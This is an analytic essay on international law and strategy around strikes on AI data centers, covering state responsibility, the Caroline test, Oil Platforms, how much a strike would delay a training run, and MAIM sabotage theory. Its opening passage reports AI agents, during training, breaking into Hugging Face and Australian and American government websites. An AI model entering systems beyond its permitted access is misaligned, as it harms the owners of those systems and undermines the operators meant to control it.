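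In July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face is an American company, so that break-in raised no obvious dispute between states. OpenAI found the Australian breach in August while reviewing its training incidents. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

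The public learned of the breach from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) in New York on 24 September. Anthony Albanese said that an agent had "infiltrated" a government website and that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, was helping to investigate. He told the UN General Assembly that the breach was unacceptable. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026), his government set up a task force and used the incident to support an international call for control of frontier AI, which it and more than 20 other countries had joined a few days earlier.

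On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to an Australian parliamentary committee in Sydney. Its chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had by then confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and that it had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide about similar incidents. The government was considering whether the breach had broken Australian law and whether to make companies report such incidents. Kwon supported mandatory disclosure, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

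Albanese raised the intrusion with Sam Altman and said it was OpenAI's responsibility to explain the breaches. Australia thus treated the intrusion as a company's failure, and by the time of the hearing no government seems to have publicly called it an act of the United States. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) reports that agents had also entered American government websites, including the Commerce Department's and the Securities and Exchange Commission's.

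This fits the articles on state responsibility. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States and wasn't using any public power. There is no sign that an American official ordered or controlled the intrusion, and the US government didn't adopt it afterwards. OpenAI hadn't asked for the intrusion either.

This is still a weak precedent, because Australia had other reasons not to blame the US government. The two countries are close allies, Australia wants American AI investment, and the known damage was slight. Australia does blame governments for hacking when it thinks it has the evidence. In July 2021 it joined the United States and others in accusing China's Ministry of State Security of exploiting Microsoft's email software and using contract hackers. If the model in June had belonged to a Chinese company, Australia might have looked much harder for evidence that a government was involved.

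Even proof that Washington had ordered the intrusion might not have settled whether it was unlawful. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes how governments disagree about hacking that causes no damage. France and the African Union hold that a state violates another's sovereignty by any unauthorized access to networks on its territory. Most Western governments also look for physical damage, lost functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions, and the United States has avoided taking a position. An intrusion in which a model read some statistics and saved a few files might not meet the Western test, and it would fall far short of an armed attack by any government's standard.

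Australia's position could become stronger under the duty to prevent harm. In June the American government could plausibly say it didn't know that a company's model might enter a foreign health portal during a test, since OpenAI itself didn't notice the intrusion until August. It can no longer say that. Only a week before the October hearing, OpenAI had to report another intrusion, this time to the state of New South Wales. If American companies' agents keep entering foreign government systems and Washington does nothing, other governments could reasonably argue that it knew of the risk and failed to take care.

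## Necessity, last resort and strikes that only delay a program

Even if A somehow persuaded other governments that C was responsible for the training run and that the run amounted to an imminent attack, A would still have to show that it needed to use force. Its missiles would destroy the campus, but C's company would keep its engineers, its money and probably a copy of the half-trained model, and might be back at the same point within a year. This raises legal doubts about whether the strike was necessary. Strategists similarly debate whether sabotage works at all.

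### The *Caroline* test

The British raid on the *Caroline* resembles the test case in some ways. The steamer was private property moored in American territory, one American died, and Britain's quarrel was with the Canadian rebels rather than with the United States. In a letter reprinted in *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017), Daniel Webster wrote that Britain would have to show that warning the people on board was impracticable or useless, that the attackers could not wait for daylight, that seizing the ship would not have been enough, and that they did "nothing unreasonable or excessive". Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted these principles but insisted that the facts satisfied them.

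Craig Forcese, in *The Law of the Day*, separates Webster's formula into necessity, proportionality and imminence. Necessity is about whether force is needed at all, and proportionality is about how much. If A could stop the training run by talking to C, even a small strike would be unnecessary. If A did need force but could stop the run by destroying one building, destroying all ten would be disproportionate. (This is separate from the proportionality rule in humanitarian law.)

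In *Docking the Caroline*, Green compares Webster's formula with what governments have said since 1945. They rarely mention the *Caroline*, though almost all accept that self-defense must be necessary and proportionate. Israel mentioned it when defending the Osirak raid, but only to say that the test did not apply. Uganda cited it when condemning the raid. Green also finds that a state can act in self-defense even when its survival is not at stake. Most governments accepted Britain's recapture of the Falkland Islands in 1982 as self-defense, although losing the islands would hardly have endangered Britain.

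Lawyers disagree about what "last resort" requires. On a strict view, a state may use force only after every peaceful means has failed. Green rejects this, because governments don't act as if it bound them and a state under attack may have no time to negotiate. He thinks the state must have "no reasonable choice of means". He also quotes 2005 principles from Chatham House, a British think tank, which require that there be no practical alternative likely to end or avert the attack. On this view, A could skip diplomacy that was certain to fail, but couldn't skip it just because it was slow.

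The International Court of Justice has twice found American force unnecessary. In the *Nicaragua* case, the court noted that the American measures began months after El Salvador had repelled the rebels' main offensive, when the worst danger had passed. In the 2003 case about Iranian oil platforms, the court saw no evidence that the United States had ever complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, though it had complained repeatedly about mines. If A had never complained to B or C about the campus, lawyers for B and C would make the same point.

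### Emergencies and countermeasures

Lawyers also use "necessity" to mean a plea of emergency that doesn't depend on an armed attack, as in the *Torrey Canyon* bombing. Article 25 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allows this plea only if breaking a rule is "the only way" to deal with the peril and doesn't seriously harm an essential interest of the other states involved. According to Green, the International Law Commission thought the *Caroline* affair was really a case of this kind, but under the very different law on force at that time.

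Necessity cannot excuse aggression because Article 26 rules out the plea for any breach of a peremptory norm, a rule that no state may set aside. Some lawyers argue that minor uses of force fall outside this exclusion, but destroying a gigawatt of computing with missiles would not be minor. The plea is hard to establish even when no force is used. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's use of it to justify abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube, partly because the feared environmental damage was uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with it.

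Article 50 likewise bars the use of force as a countermeasure. Even if C's project broke a duty owed to A, A could respond only with peaceful steps, such as suspending its own duties to C under a trade agreement.

### If the danger returns

Force can be necessary for self-defense even if it doesn't end a threat forever. Sinking an invasion fleet is necessary because it stops the invasion, even if the enemy can build another fleet. A strike on a program has no particular attack to stop and can only delay the other state's capability. If the delay is five months, the attacking state will soon face the same choice again, against a country that now has a good reason to want weapons.

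One main reply is that delay is valuable if the attacker uses it for diplomacy. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can hold off destabilizing projects "for some years until states can transition" to a system they can verify. The other is that A can strike again whenever C rebuilds, and enough delays amount to prevention.

The diplomatic reply depends on talks eventually removing the danger, so A has to explain why it didn't hold them before the strike. A would have a reasonable explanation if C had refused to talk, or if the run would have finished before the talks did.

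The argument for repeated strikes depends on how we measure proportionality. Green finds that most governments compare a response with what is needed to end the attack rather than with the attack's size. During its 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel spoke of what was necessary "to remove the overall threat". By that standard, A could claim a right to as many strikes as it needs to remove the threat. But strikes repeated over several years are a war, and A would need to show each time that it still had no other means.

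### Time bought in Iraq and Iran

Iraq still had no nuclear weapon in 1991, ten years after Israel destroyed Osirak. It's hard to say how much of the delay the raid caused, though its defenders see the delay as a success. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in a 2011 study that the effects were mixed. The raid closed off the plutonium route and left Iraq with a slower and more difficult one, but it also triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Dan Reiter wrote in 2005 that Iraq's nuclear effort grew after the raid from about 400 scientists and $400 million to about 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

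Richard Betts argued in 2006 that there was no evidence Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor had delayed Iraq's nuclear program at all. That may go too far, since without the raid Saddam Hussein might have had a reactor as well as a secret enrichment program. But nobody has produced a widely accepted estimate of the net delay, and the raid could have sped the program up. The 1991 Gulf War and the intrusive inspections that followed ended the program, and Israel could not have planned on either when it attacked.

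Syria is a better case for the attackers. It never rebuilt the reactor at al-Kibar, and by 2014 the Islamic State controlled the area. However, Syria had depended on North Korean help, according to the US government, and it descended into civil war less than four years after the raid.

Estimates of how long the June 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from months to years. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, said Iran would need years to rebuild several important sites, and in July the Pentagon's spokesman put the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi of the IAEA thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. These officials were partly estimating different things. It takes much longer to rebuild an enrichment industry than to make one bomb from existing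 material, and Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the strikes.

The delay did not lead to a settlement. Israel had attacked two days before a planned sixth round of American–Iranian talks, which never took place. Iran then restricted inspections, and about eight months later Israel and the United States attacked again. If the Pentagon's upper estimate of the delay was right, they could have waited until mid-2027. The 2026 war had other aims too, so its date doesn't prove the estimate wrong. But the sequence looks more like repeated delay than time used for diplomacy.

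Negotiation had gained more time than that. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before. The deal was supposed to keep it at about a year for at least ten years, but the United States withdrew after three.

### How much time would A gain?

How long a strike would delay an AI company depends largely on how much computing power the company has elsewhere. The campus uses 1 gigawatt. OpenAI said it had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, so losing a site of this size then would have removed roughly half of its capacity. Companies have expanded since, so the share would probably be smaller now.

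C's company can recover in three ways, and the slowest matter little if one of the others is quick:

- **Rebuild.** Assume that this takes 18 months, including the wait for chips.
- **Rent.** Assume that the company can find another 100 megawatts each month, so that it replaces the campus in ten months.
- **Use better algorithms.** In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14.

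The rebuilding and renting times are illustrative assumptions. If the strike destroys a share *s* of the company's computing power, more efficient algorithms make up for the loss after 8 × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) months. A company that loses half its computing power must halve the amount it needs once, which takes 8 months, and a company that loses three quarters must halve it twice, which takes 16.

| Share of the owner's computing destroyed | Better algorithms | Rent | Rebuild | Shortest | Renting and better algorithms together |
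|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 months | 10 months | 18 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 10 months | 18 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 75% | 16 months | 10 months | 18 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 90% | 27 months | 10 months | 18 months | 10 months | 6 months |

The last column is more realistic than the "shortest" column, because the company would use more than one remedy. It could also resume from a saved copy of the model. If the run had two months left and half of the company's computing survived, finishing it on the surviving chips would take four months, so the strike would delay it by only two months.

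Other assumptions make the delay longer. Researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the strike would slow that work too. If nobody had chips to rent out, a company that lost 90 percent of its computing would need the full 18 months. The estimate from Ho and colleagues may not describe today's progress well, because it uses models released up to 2023.

How much this helps A depends on the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If C leads A by seven months and the strike delays C's company by four, C is still three months ahead. If nobody would rent computing to the company, losing half its computing would delay it by eight months, and A would move one month ahead.

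A would not necessarily move ahead of C as a country, however. C may have another developer only a month or two behind the first. Developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated that the best of these were about a year behind the frontier in 2024 but only about three months behind in October 2025. If that is still roughly right, delaying one company by much more than three months may not keep the capability out of the world for longer. (Followers learn from the leader, so they might slow down too if the leader stopped.)

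C's government could also order its other companies to lend their chips to the damaged project. The loss should then be measured against the country's total computing power. If C had 20 gigawatts in total, A would have destroyed 5 percent, and better algorithms would offset that loss in less than three weeks. To delay the project by years, A would have to destroy most of C's computing power and keep destroying its replacements.

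### Whether sabotage would work

Critics of MAIM reached a similar conclusion without this arithmetic. Wildeford and his coauthor Oscar Delaney point out that companies can rebuild a data center or move training elsewhere, and may increasingly spread it over many sites. MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI projects rather than stop them, because developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier version if something fails. By MIRI's account, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The projects slowed but never stopped, though MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small.

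Mazarr doubts that either superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's country without nuclear weapons. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent the attack. He and his RAND colleagues had also argued that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a country that gave up its AI program to avoid sabotage would lose about as much as it would in the attack.

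Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI development is vulnerable now, even if that may change later. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting the buildings and the chip supply would take time and money that a company would rather spend on getting ahead.

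The comparison with nuclear programs partly supports each side. An AI company can copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and keep them in another country, whereas enriched uranium can't be copied. Engineers can take their knowledge to other employers, and many methods are published. Advanced chips are the main exception. Only a few factories can make them, so replacements for a gigawatt of lost chips would have to come largely from other buyers' orders. Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest point is therefore about chips, but it supports restricting supply rather than bombing one campus. Their claim about moving data centers underground looks weaker now that the UAE has responded to Iranian attacks by planning to put part of its AI campus underground.

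Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, offers personal guesses about a scenario in which China tries to stop the United States. He puts the chance that China would expect superintelligence to disempower it at about 70 percent. If China expected this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. The attacks he considers range from hacking to nuclear strikes. In the table's last column, destroying one campus barely reaches his six-month threshold, even when the campus held 90 percent of its owner's computing.

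Hendrycks and Khoja's most important reply is that MAIM can be useful without stopping anyone. They argue that escalating sabotage shows a rival how worried other states are, makes the riskiest methods less attractive and forces the rival to spend money on protection, and that if the rival continues anyway, other states will know its intentions are hostile. This is a reasonable theory of bargaining, but it would hurt A's legal case, because self-defense permits only force needed to stop an attack and doesn't cover force used to send a message or test the other side's intentions.

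### What A would have to try first

Washington objected that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means before the Osirak raid. Iran's opponents could later point to more than two decades of trying such means, but a state that struck commercial AI data centers would have very little to point to.

| Means | Nuclear precedent | AI counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | European talks with Iran from 2003, then the 2015 deal | A US–China dialogue agreed in September |
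| Inspection | IAEA safeguards | None |
| Export controls | Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control forum formed in the 1970s | American controls on advanced chips since 2022 |
| Security Council | Binding demands and sanctions on Iran from 2006 | None |

Export controls are the closest counterpart, but A can use them only if it or its friends supply something C needs. They also work slowly and don't affect chips already installed on the campus.

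AI data centers have no history of inspections and Security Council action like Iran's, where each refusal or broken commitment became evidence for the next step. A could still make an offer without an institution, which would weaken any argument that the lack of one left it no reasonable alternative to force. It could propose that neutral experts watch C's training run in return for access to A's own data centers, or ask C to pause the run for a few weeks while they talk. If C refused, the refusal would support A's claim of necessity better than anything its spies could provide. A complaint to the Security Council would put the refusal on record, even if C could veto a resolution.

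A would probably answer that it had no time. This is hard to believe about the campus itself, which would take a year or more to build and be visible to satellites. A would have a better excuse if it could prove that the model's abilities had jumped suddenly halfway through training.

Mazarr's version of restraint is a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs. He also recommends resilience, as do Frelinger and Mueller. Under the Chatham House formula, A must try resilience before it strikes if that would probably avert the attack A fears. A's case assumes that nothing could protect it from superintelligence, so anyone who doubts that forecast will also doubt that the strike was necessary.

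C's lawyers would certainly quote the MAIM paper's own doubt that bombing is needed when lesser sabotage may be enough. Theft might be enough too. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A defender of MAIM replied under their article that stealing a model is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between countries. Stealing the model would break C's laws and perhaps violate its sovereignty, but copying files is not a use of force. If A fears that C alone will have superintelligence, and A's spies can copy the model, missiles are not its only remaining option. Theft would not help if A feared that nobody could control the model, because it would create a second copy.

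## Whether destroying a company's data center abroad is an armed attack on its home state

If A can't justify its strike, another state may have a right to respond with force, and A will care a great deal which state that is. B, the host state, may be small and anxious to avoid a war, while C, the company's home state, may be a military power that A would rather not fight.

B's right of self-defense is easier to establish. A bombarded B's territory, and wrecking a gigawatt campus with missiles is far more serious than a frontier incident, so B has suffered an armed attack, whoever owned the buildings. But B may use force only while it is still needed. If A declares that it has finished and stops firing, a counterattack weeks later would look like a reprisal, and most lawyers think the UN Charter bans armed reprisals.

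For C to claim self-defense on its own account, it has to show that A attacked C, even though nothing landed on C's soil.

### What counts as attacking a state

In 1974 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Definition of Aggression to guide the Security Council. Article 3 lists acts such as invading or bombarding another state's territory, blockading its ports, and attacking its armed forces or its "marine and air fleets". It does not list attacks on companies or their property abroad. Aggression is not quite the same as armed attack, but the International Court of Justice drew on the Definition in the *Nicaragua* case to decide what counts as an armed attack. NATO's founding treaty also leaves companies out of its promise of mutual defense, which covers members' territory, forces, vessels and aircraft.

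C's lawyers could reply that the 1974 list is open, since Article 4 allows the Security Council to add to it. They could also argue that the drafters included fleets because trading nations depended on them, and that a country may now depend more on its cloud companies than on its merchant ships. But some governments worried even about including fleets. According to the United Nations' *Definition of Aggression*, a history of the text, they feared that a coastal state would commit aggression by protecting its fish stocks from foreign boats, and the drafters added a note to reassure them. Some lawyers also think that an attack on a single merchant ship doesn't count as an attack on a fleet. If they are right, C would have to show a campaign against its companies rather than the loss of one campus.

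The law does connect a company with its home state when deciding which state can bring a claim on the company's behalf. The leading case, *Barcelona Traction* (1970), concerned an electricity company that operated in Spain, was incorporated in Canada and belonged mostly to Belgians. A Spanish court had declared it bankrupt, and Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the shareholders. The International Court of Justice dismissed the case because, in general, only the state of incorporation can bring a claim for harm to a company. So C may demand redress from A for what happened to its company, but D normally may not, even though its fund provided 40 percent of the finance. The court did not address which state may go to war over such harm.

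They also worried that letting shareholders' governments sue would create "confusion and insecurity in international economic relations". The confusion would be much worse if those governments could also claim self-defense, because a strike on one company could give dozens of states a right to use force. TechSpot reported that in April 2026 an Iranian military spokesman threatened the energy and computing facilities of companies with American shareholders. Almost every large listed company has American shareholders.

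### Ships, citizens and embassies

C would have to argue by analogy, most obviously with merchant ships. In May 1975 Cambodian forces seized the American container ship *Mayaguez*, and the United States used force to recover it and cited Article 51. Many governments accept that an attack on a merchant ship can be an attack on the state whose flag it flies. But a ship on the high seas is in no state's territory, and if its flag state doesn't protect it, perhaps no one will. A data center is always in some country's territory, and that country already has the right to defend it, so C's claim would add a second victim state to the one the law already recognizes.

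Attacks on citizens abroad are a more emotional case. In June 1976 hijackers took an Air France airliner to Entebbe, in Uganda, and held hostages, mainly Israeli and Jewish passengers. Israeli commandos flew in a week later without Uganda's permission and freed about a hundred people. Israel argued that a state may rescue its nationals if the local government can't or won't protect them, and the United States agreed. The Security Council adopted no resolution, because a British and American draft condemning hijacking won only six votes and African governments didn't put their draft condemning Israel to a vote.

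Even supporters of the Entebbe raid usually defend it as a rescue from continuing danger. By the time C learned that missiles had hit the campus, there would be nobody left to rescue, so the precedent would justify an evacuation at most. The doctrine of protecting citizens abroad also has a bad reputation because Russia cited it when invading Georgia in 2008, after handing out Russian passports there. In 2000, a member of the International Law Commission proposed adding a narrow version to the rules on diplomatic protection, but his colleagues rejected it.

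Embassies are a better precedent for self-defense, although they stand on the host country's territory. In April 2024 an Israeli air strike on an Iranian consular building in Damascus killed several Revolutionary Guard officers, including two generals. Iran fired drones and missiles at Israel twelve days later, citing Article 51 and calling the Damascus strike an armed attack. Israel said the building was a military site, and Western governments condemned Iran's response, so it's hard to say how many governments accepted Iran's argument. The United States had used much the same argument for its missile strikes in 1998, after the bombing of its embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Both governments had lost official premises and state employees. The campus of C's company is neither an embassy nor a government office, and most of it is for paying customers.

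Governments have usually not claimed to be under attack when their companies were harmed abroad. France condemned the Osirak raid as a wrong done to Iraq, although the raid killed a French engineer. In August 2025 Russian missiles hit a Flex electronics factory in Mukachevo, in western Ukraine, and injured more than a dozen people. Ukraine's president called the factory an American business, and Trump said he was unhappy about the strike, but the United States didn't claim that Russia had attacked the United States. Flex is run largely from Texas but incorporated in Singapore, so its home state under the *Barcelona Traction* test is Singapore, which was even less inclined to treat the strike as an attack on itself.

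### The Oil Platforms case

A ruling about ships comes closest to answering C's question. During the Iran–Iraq war, both sides attacked neutral shipping in the Persian Gulf, and Kuwait put some of its tankers under the American flag so that the US Navy would escort them. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit one of these tankers, the *Sea Isle City*, and injured six crew members. Three days later, American warships destroyed one Iranian oil platform and badly damaged another. In April 1988 a mine damaged the frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* and injured ten sailors, and the Navy attacked two more groups of platforms. *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003* (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, 2018) points out that the National Iranian Oil Company owned all of these platforms and ran them commercially.

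Iran sued under a 1955 friendship treaty. The United States answered that it had acted in self-defense after a series of attacks, and the International Court of Justice (2003) examined each attack in turn.

| Incident | Connection with the United States | What the Court held |
|---|---|---|
| Mine hits the tanker *Bridgeton*, July 1987 | American flag | No proof that anyone laid the mine to harm this or other American ships |
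| Mine hits the tanker *Texaco Caribbean*, August 1987 | American owner, foreign flag | An attack on the ship is not in itself an attack on the United States |
| Shots at Navy helicopters, October 1987 | Armed forces | No persuasive evidence that it happened |
| Missile hits the *Sea Isle City*, October 1987 | American flag | No proof that Iran fired it, and at that range it could not have been aimed at this ship |
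| Mine hits the *Samuel B. Roberts*, April 1988 | Warship | Mining one warship might be enough, but the evidence against Iran was inconclusive |

The United States had the burden of proof because it claimed self-defense. The judges therefore didn't have to decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile. If the evidence against Iran was too weak, the American claim failed. The United States' main witness was a Kuwaiti officer who had seen a missile pass overhead but not its launch or impact. He gave his statement ten years later, and the Arabic version left out the missile's direction. The United States also cited a shipping information service, a shipowners' association and a defense journal that had blamed Iran, but the Court dismissed their reports as secondary evidence because it didn't know what they were based on.

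C would easily satisfy those parts of the ruling. Everybody would know that the missiles came from A, and A would presumably explain that it had meant to stop C's company. A's intent would be much clearer than the intent behind a mine drifting in a shipping lane.

The difficulty is that an American company owned the *Texaco Caribbean*, and the Court said this made no difference because the ship flew another country's flag. The *Sea Isle City* was legally American because Kuwait had put it under the American flag, although its business was Kuwaiti. C's company can't do the same for a building in B, because there is no register that would make the building legally part of C. The Court added that even all the incidents together didn't amount to an armed attack on the United States.

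The Court also found that the American strikes on the platforms were not justified as a response. The United States said that Iranian forces used the platforms to watch shipping, relay military messages and launch attacks by boat and helicopter. Iran admitted to a limited military presence, which it said was defensive. The Court was not convinced that the military activity on the first group of platforms was as important as the United States claimed, and it had no such evidence about the others. It noted that American forces had hit one platform as a "target of opportunity". It thought that the first operation might have been proportionate if it had been necessary, but not the second. The second was part of a larger response to a mine that had killed nobody, and that response also destroyed two Iranian frigates. If C bombed A's commercial data centers in response to the loss of its campus,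 it would have to show that destroying them was necessary to stop A's attacks, not just that they were similar to what A had destroyed.

The United States rejects much of the ruling. William Taft, then the State Department's chief lawyer, wrote in 2004 that a state need not prove that an attacker meant to harm it in particular. He thought such a requirement would reward indiscriminate attacks. The journal article *The Oil Platforms Case* concludes that the Court should not have handled the dispute as it did and that it dealt with self-defense inadequately. The self-defense findings also didn't decide who won. Iran lost its claim because the treaty protected only trade between the two countries, and the Court found that the strikes hadn't interrupted any. But even accepting Taft's objection would only spare C from proving that the attacker meant to harm it, which C can prove anyway, and wouldn't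 make a company's property the state's.

### Changing the campus

C's claim would be stronger or weaker if some facts about the campus were different.

Suppose the servers were on a military base that C's forces occupied in B. A missile strike on the base would be an attack on C's armed forces, which is on the 1974 list. The Court was willing to consider that damage to a single warship might be enough. It would hardly matter if a private contractor owned the servers. B would also be a victim, because a foreign base remains part of the host's territory.

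The 50 megawatts that C's forces rent in the original test case are harder to classify, and A's two defenses conflict. To argue that the campus was a military objective, A has to say that C's forces used it for real military work, but the better A proves this, the more the strike looks like an attack on C's forces. If A says instead that it was only targeting a company's training run, C loses its best argument that it was attacked, but A has admitted to bombing a civilian site. Iran faced a similar problem. According to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026), Iranian state media called the Amazon sites legitimate targets because the American military was using AI hosted on Amazon's cloud for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Washington could have cited this as evidence that Iran was aiming at the US military.

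Next, suppose the campus held C's government records under a data-embassy agreement. Estonia signed the first of these with Luxembourg in 2017 so that its government could keep running if it lost control of its own servers. It stores copies of important state databases in a data center there, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter Estonia's part without permission. Destroying such a site would damage state property and perhaps a state's ability to collect taxes or prove who owns which house. C would have a better claim to have suffered an armed attack than a company's home state ordinarily would, though the claim is untested. The agreement binds only the two governments that signed it, so A has not promised to respect the premises. And if C could restore everything from other copies by the next morning, a court might see the strike as a violation of C's rights but not an armed attack.

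Suppose the strike killed 200 engineers from C. The politics would change immediately, and in law C could cite the 1998 American letter, which counted attacks on "nationals" as well as embassies. After a bomb in a Berlin nightclub killed American soldiers in April 1986, the United States bombed Libya and cited Article 51. The General Assembly condemned the raid by 79 votes to 28, so most governments that voted did not accept the argument even when the victims were soldiers. C would have a stronger case if A had picked the campus because of the nationality of the people inside. If the engineers died because they happened to work there, they would be victims of an attack on B, like B's own citizens in the next building.

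Finally, C's company might own the campus through a subsidiary registered in B, as multinational companies often do. Under *Barcelona Traction*, the subsidiary is a company of B, so C can't normally bring a claim on its behalf, let alone say that A attacked C by bombing the campus. An investment treaty can still allow claims for money, but it doesn't create a right to use force.

### Helping the host state

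C doesn't need to be a victim itself, because Article 51 also allows collective self-defense, in which one state helps another that has suffered an armed attack. In the *Nicaragua* case, the Court held that the attacked state must itself declare that it has suffered an armed attack and must ask for help. El Salvador had done so only long after the American operations against Nicaragua began, which counted against the United States. Robert Jennings, the British judge, dissented from parts of the ruling. He thought it might sometimes be unrealistic to demand a formal declaration and request, but he agreed that the victim must need and want help.

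So C's lawful way to join the fight is to defend B. If B declares itself attacked and asks for help, C may do whatever is necessary and proportionate to defend it, regardless of who owns the campus. Any of the customers' states could do the same. But if B's government doesn't want more missiles, it might instead accept an apology from A or wait for the crisis to pass, and C would then have no right to defend B. In the Oil Platforms case, the Court noted that the United States had not claimed to be defending other neutral states and would have needed a request from the victim to do so.

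The Security Council followed the same pattern in *Resolution 2817* (2026), which condemned Iran's attacks "against the territories" of seven Arab states and affirmed the right of individual or collective self-defense in response. The resolution also deplored the targeting of airports, energy installations and other civilian infrastructure. It took note of states' right to defend their vessels but did not mention a similar right to defend their companies. Bahrain later cited the resolution in a letter to the UN asserting its own right of individual and collective self-defense, according to GDN Online.

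### Washington's reasons after the Amazon strikes

The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf gave the United States a chance to argue that an attack on an American company is an attack on America. Ambassador Waltz's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) went to the Security Council nine days later. He wrote that the United States was protecting its forces, allies and partners in the region and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and acting in collective self-defense of Israel. He listed Iranian wrongs back to the 1979 hostage crisis but did not mention Amazon or any other company.

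Iran repeatedly gave Washington material to argue that an attack on an American company abroad was an attack on the United States. At the end of March, the Revolutionary Guards announced that for every assassination "an American company will be destroyed", according to Quesada (2026), in *IRGC Threatens to Strike U.S. Companies in the Middle East*. G42 was the only non-American company on their list, according to the Asia Society. The White House replied that the military was ready to stop Iranian attacks, Polskie Radio's *White House says U.S. military ready to counter Iran after threat* (2026) reports. The Guards said they attacked the "American company Amazon" in Bahrain in July in response to an American attack on an unfinished nuclear power plant, according to Darik News' *Ирански гвардейци атакуваха инфраструктура на Amazon в Бахрейн*. Yet US Central Command said its renewed strikes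 that month were needed to protect commercial shipping, according to Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*.

Washington thus doesn't seem to have claimed publicly that the strikes on Amazon were armed attacks on the United States. This is only modest evidence that it doubted the argument, because American aircraft were already bombing Iran when the first drones hit Amazon, and a government already at war doesn't need a new legal justification for each target. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), by a lawyer who used to help draft such letters, objects that in the legal case Washington did make, Waltz never identified the Iranian armed attack on Israel that would justify helping Israel. C, which was at peace until the missiles hit, would have to decide whether to make the argument that Washington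 left out.

### Promises to defend the host

C may also have promised in advance to protect B, though such promises vary in strength. Under an agreement signed in September 2023, the United States and Bahrain treat outside aggression against either of them as a matter of grave concern. They must meet at the most senior level and work out a response, which may be military. The American pledge to Qatar is stronger. On 1 October 2025, three weeks after Israel bombed a Hamas meeting in Doha, the White House published an executive order under which the United States regards any armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to its own peace and security. The order commits the United States to respond, with military action if necessary.

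Critical infrastructure could easily include a large data center, but even the US executive order on Qatar doesn't turn an attack on Qatar into an attack on the United States. A threat to American security is not an armed attack, and an executive order can't change the meaning of Article 51. If American forces defended Qatar, the legal basis would still be Qatar's right of self-defense and its request for help. The order is also easy to revoke, since it is not a treaty and the Senate never voted on it.

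Pledges like these affect how A should expect C to respond more than they affect the law. If C has promised to defend B and has troops there, doing nothing would damage its credibility with every other country it protects. C might then respond with force even if none of its companies owned the campus. Without a pledge, C would have to decide whether one company's buildings were worth a war. Trump decided against war in 2019 after an attack halted half of Saudi Arabia's oil production.

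## Striking a rival's computing capacity in a third country

Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, another in Syria and, with the United States, enrichment plants in Iran. Each time, the attacker feared the program of the state it bombed. In the test case, A fears C's AI but strikes B, which has no AI program that worries A and has only let a foreign company build on its territory.

Weapons programs rarely move abroad, partly because the host would control the product. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect stake of about 10 percent in Eurodif, a company that enriched uranium at Tricastin in southern France. After the 1979 revolution France never delivered any of the uranium to Iran, so those worried about Iran's ambitions had no reason to bomb Tricastin. A host would find it much harder to withhold a trained model, because the owner can send a copy home over a network or carry it on a few hard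 drives.

### Computing abroad

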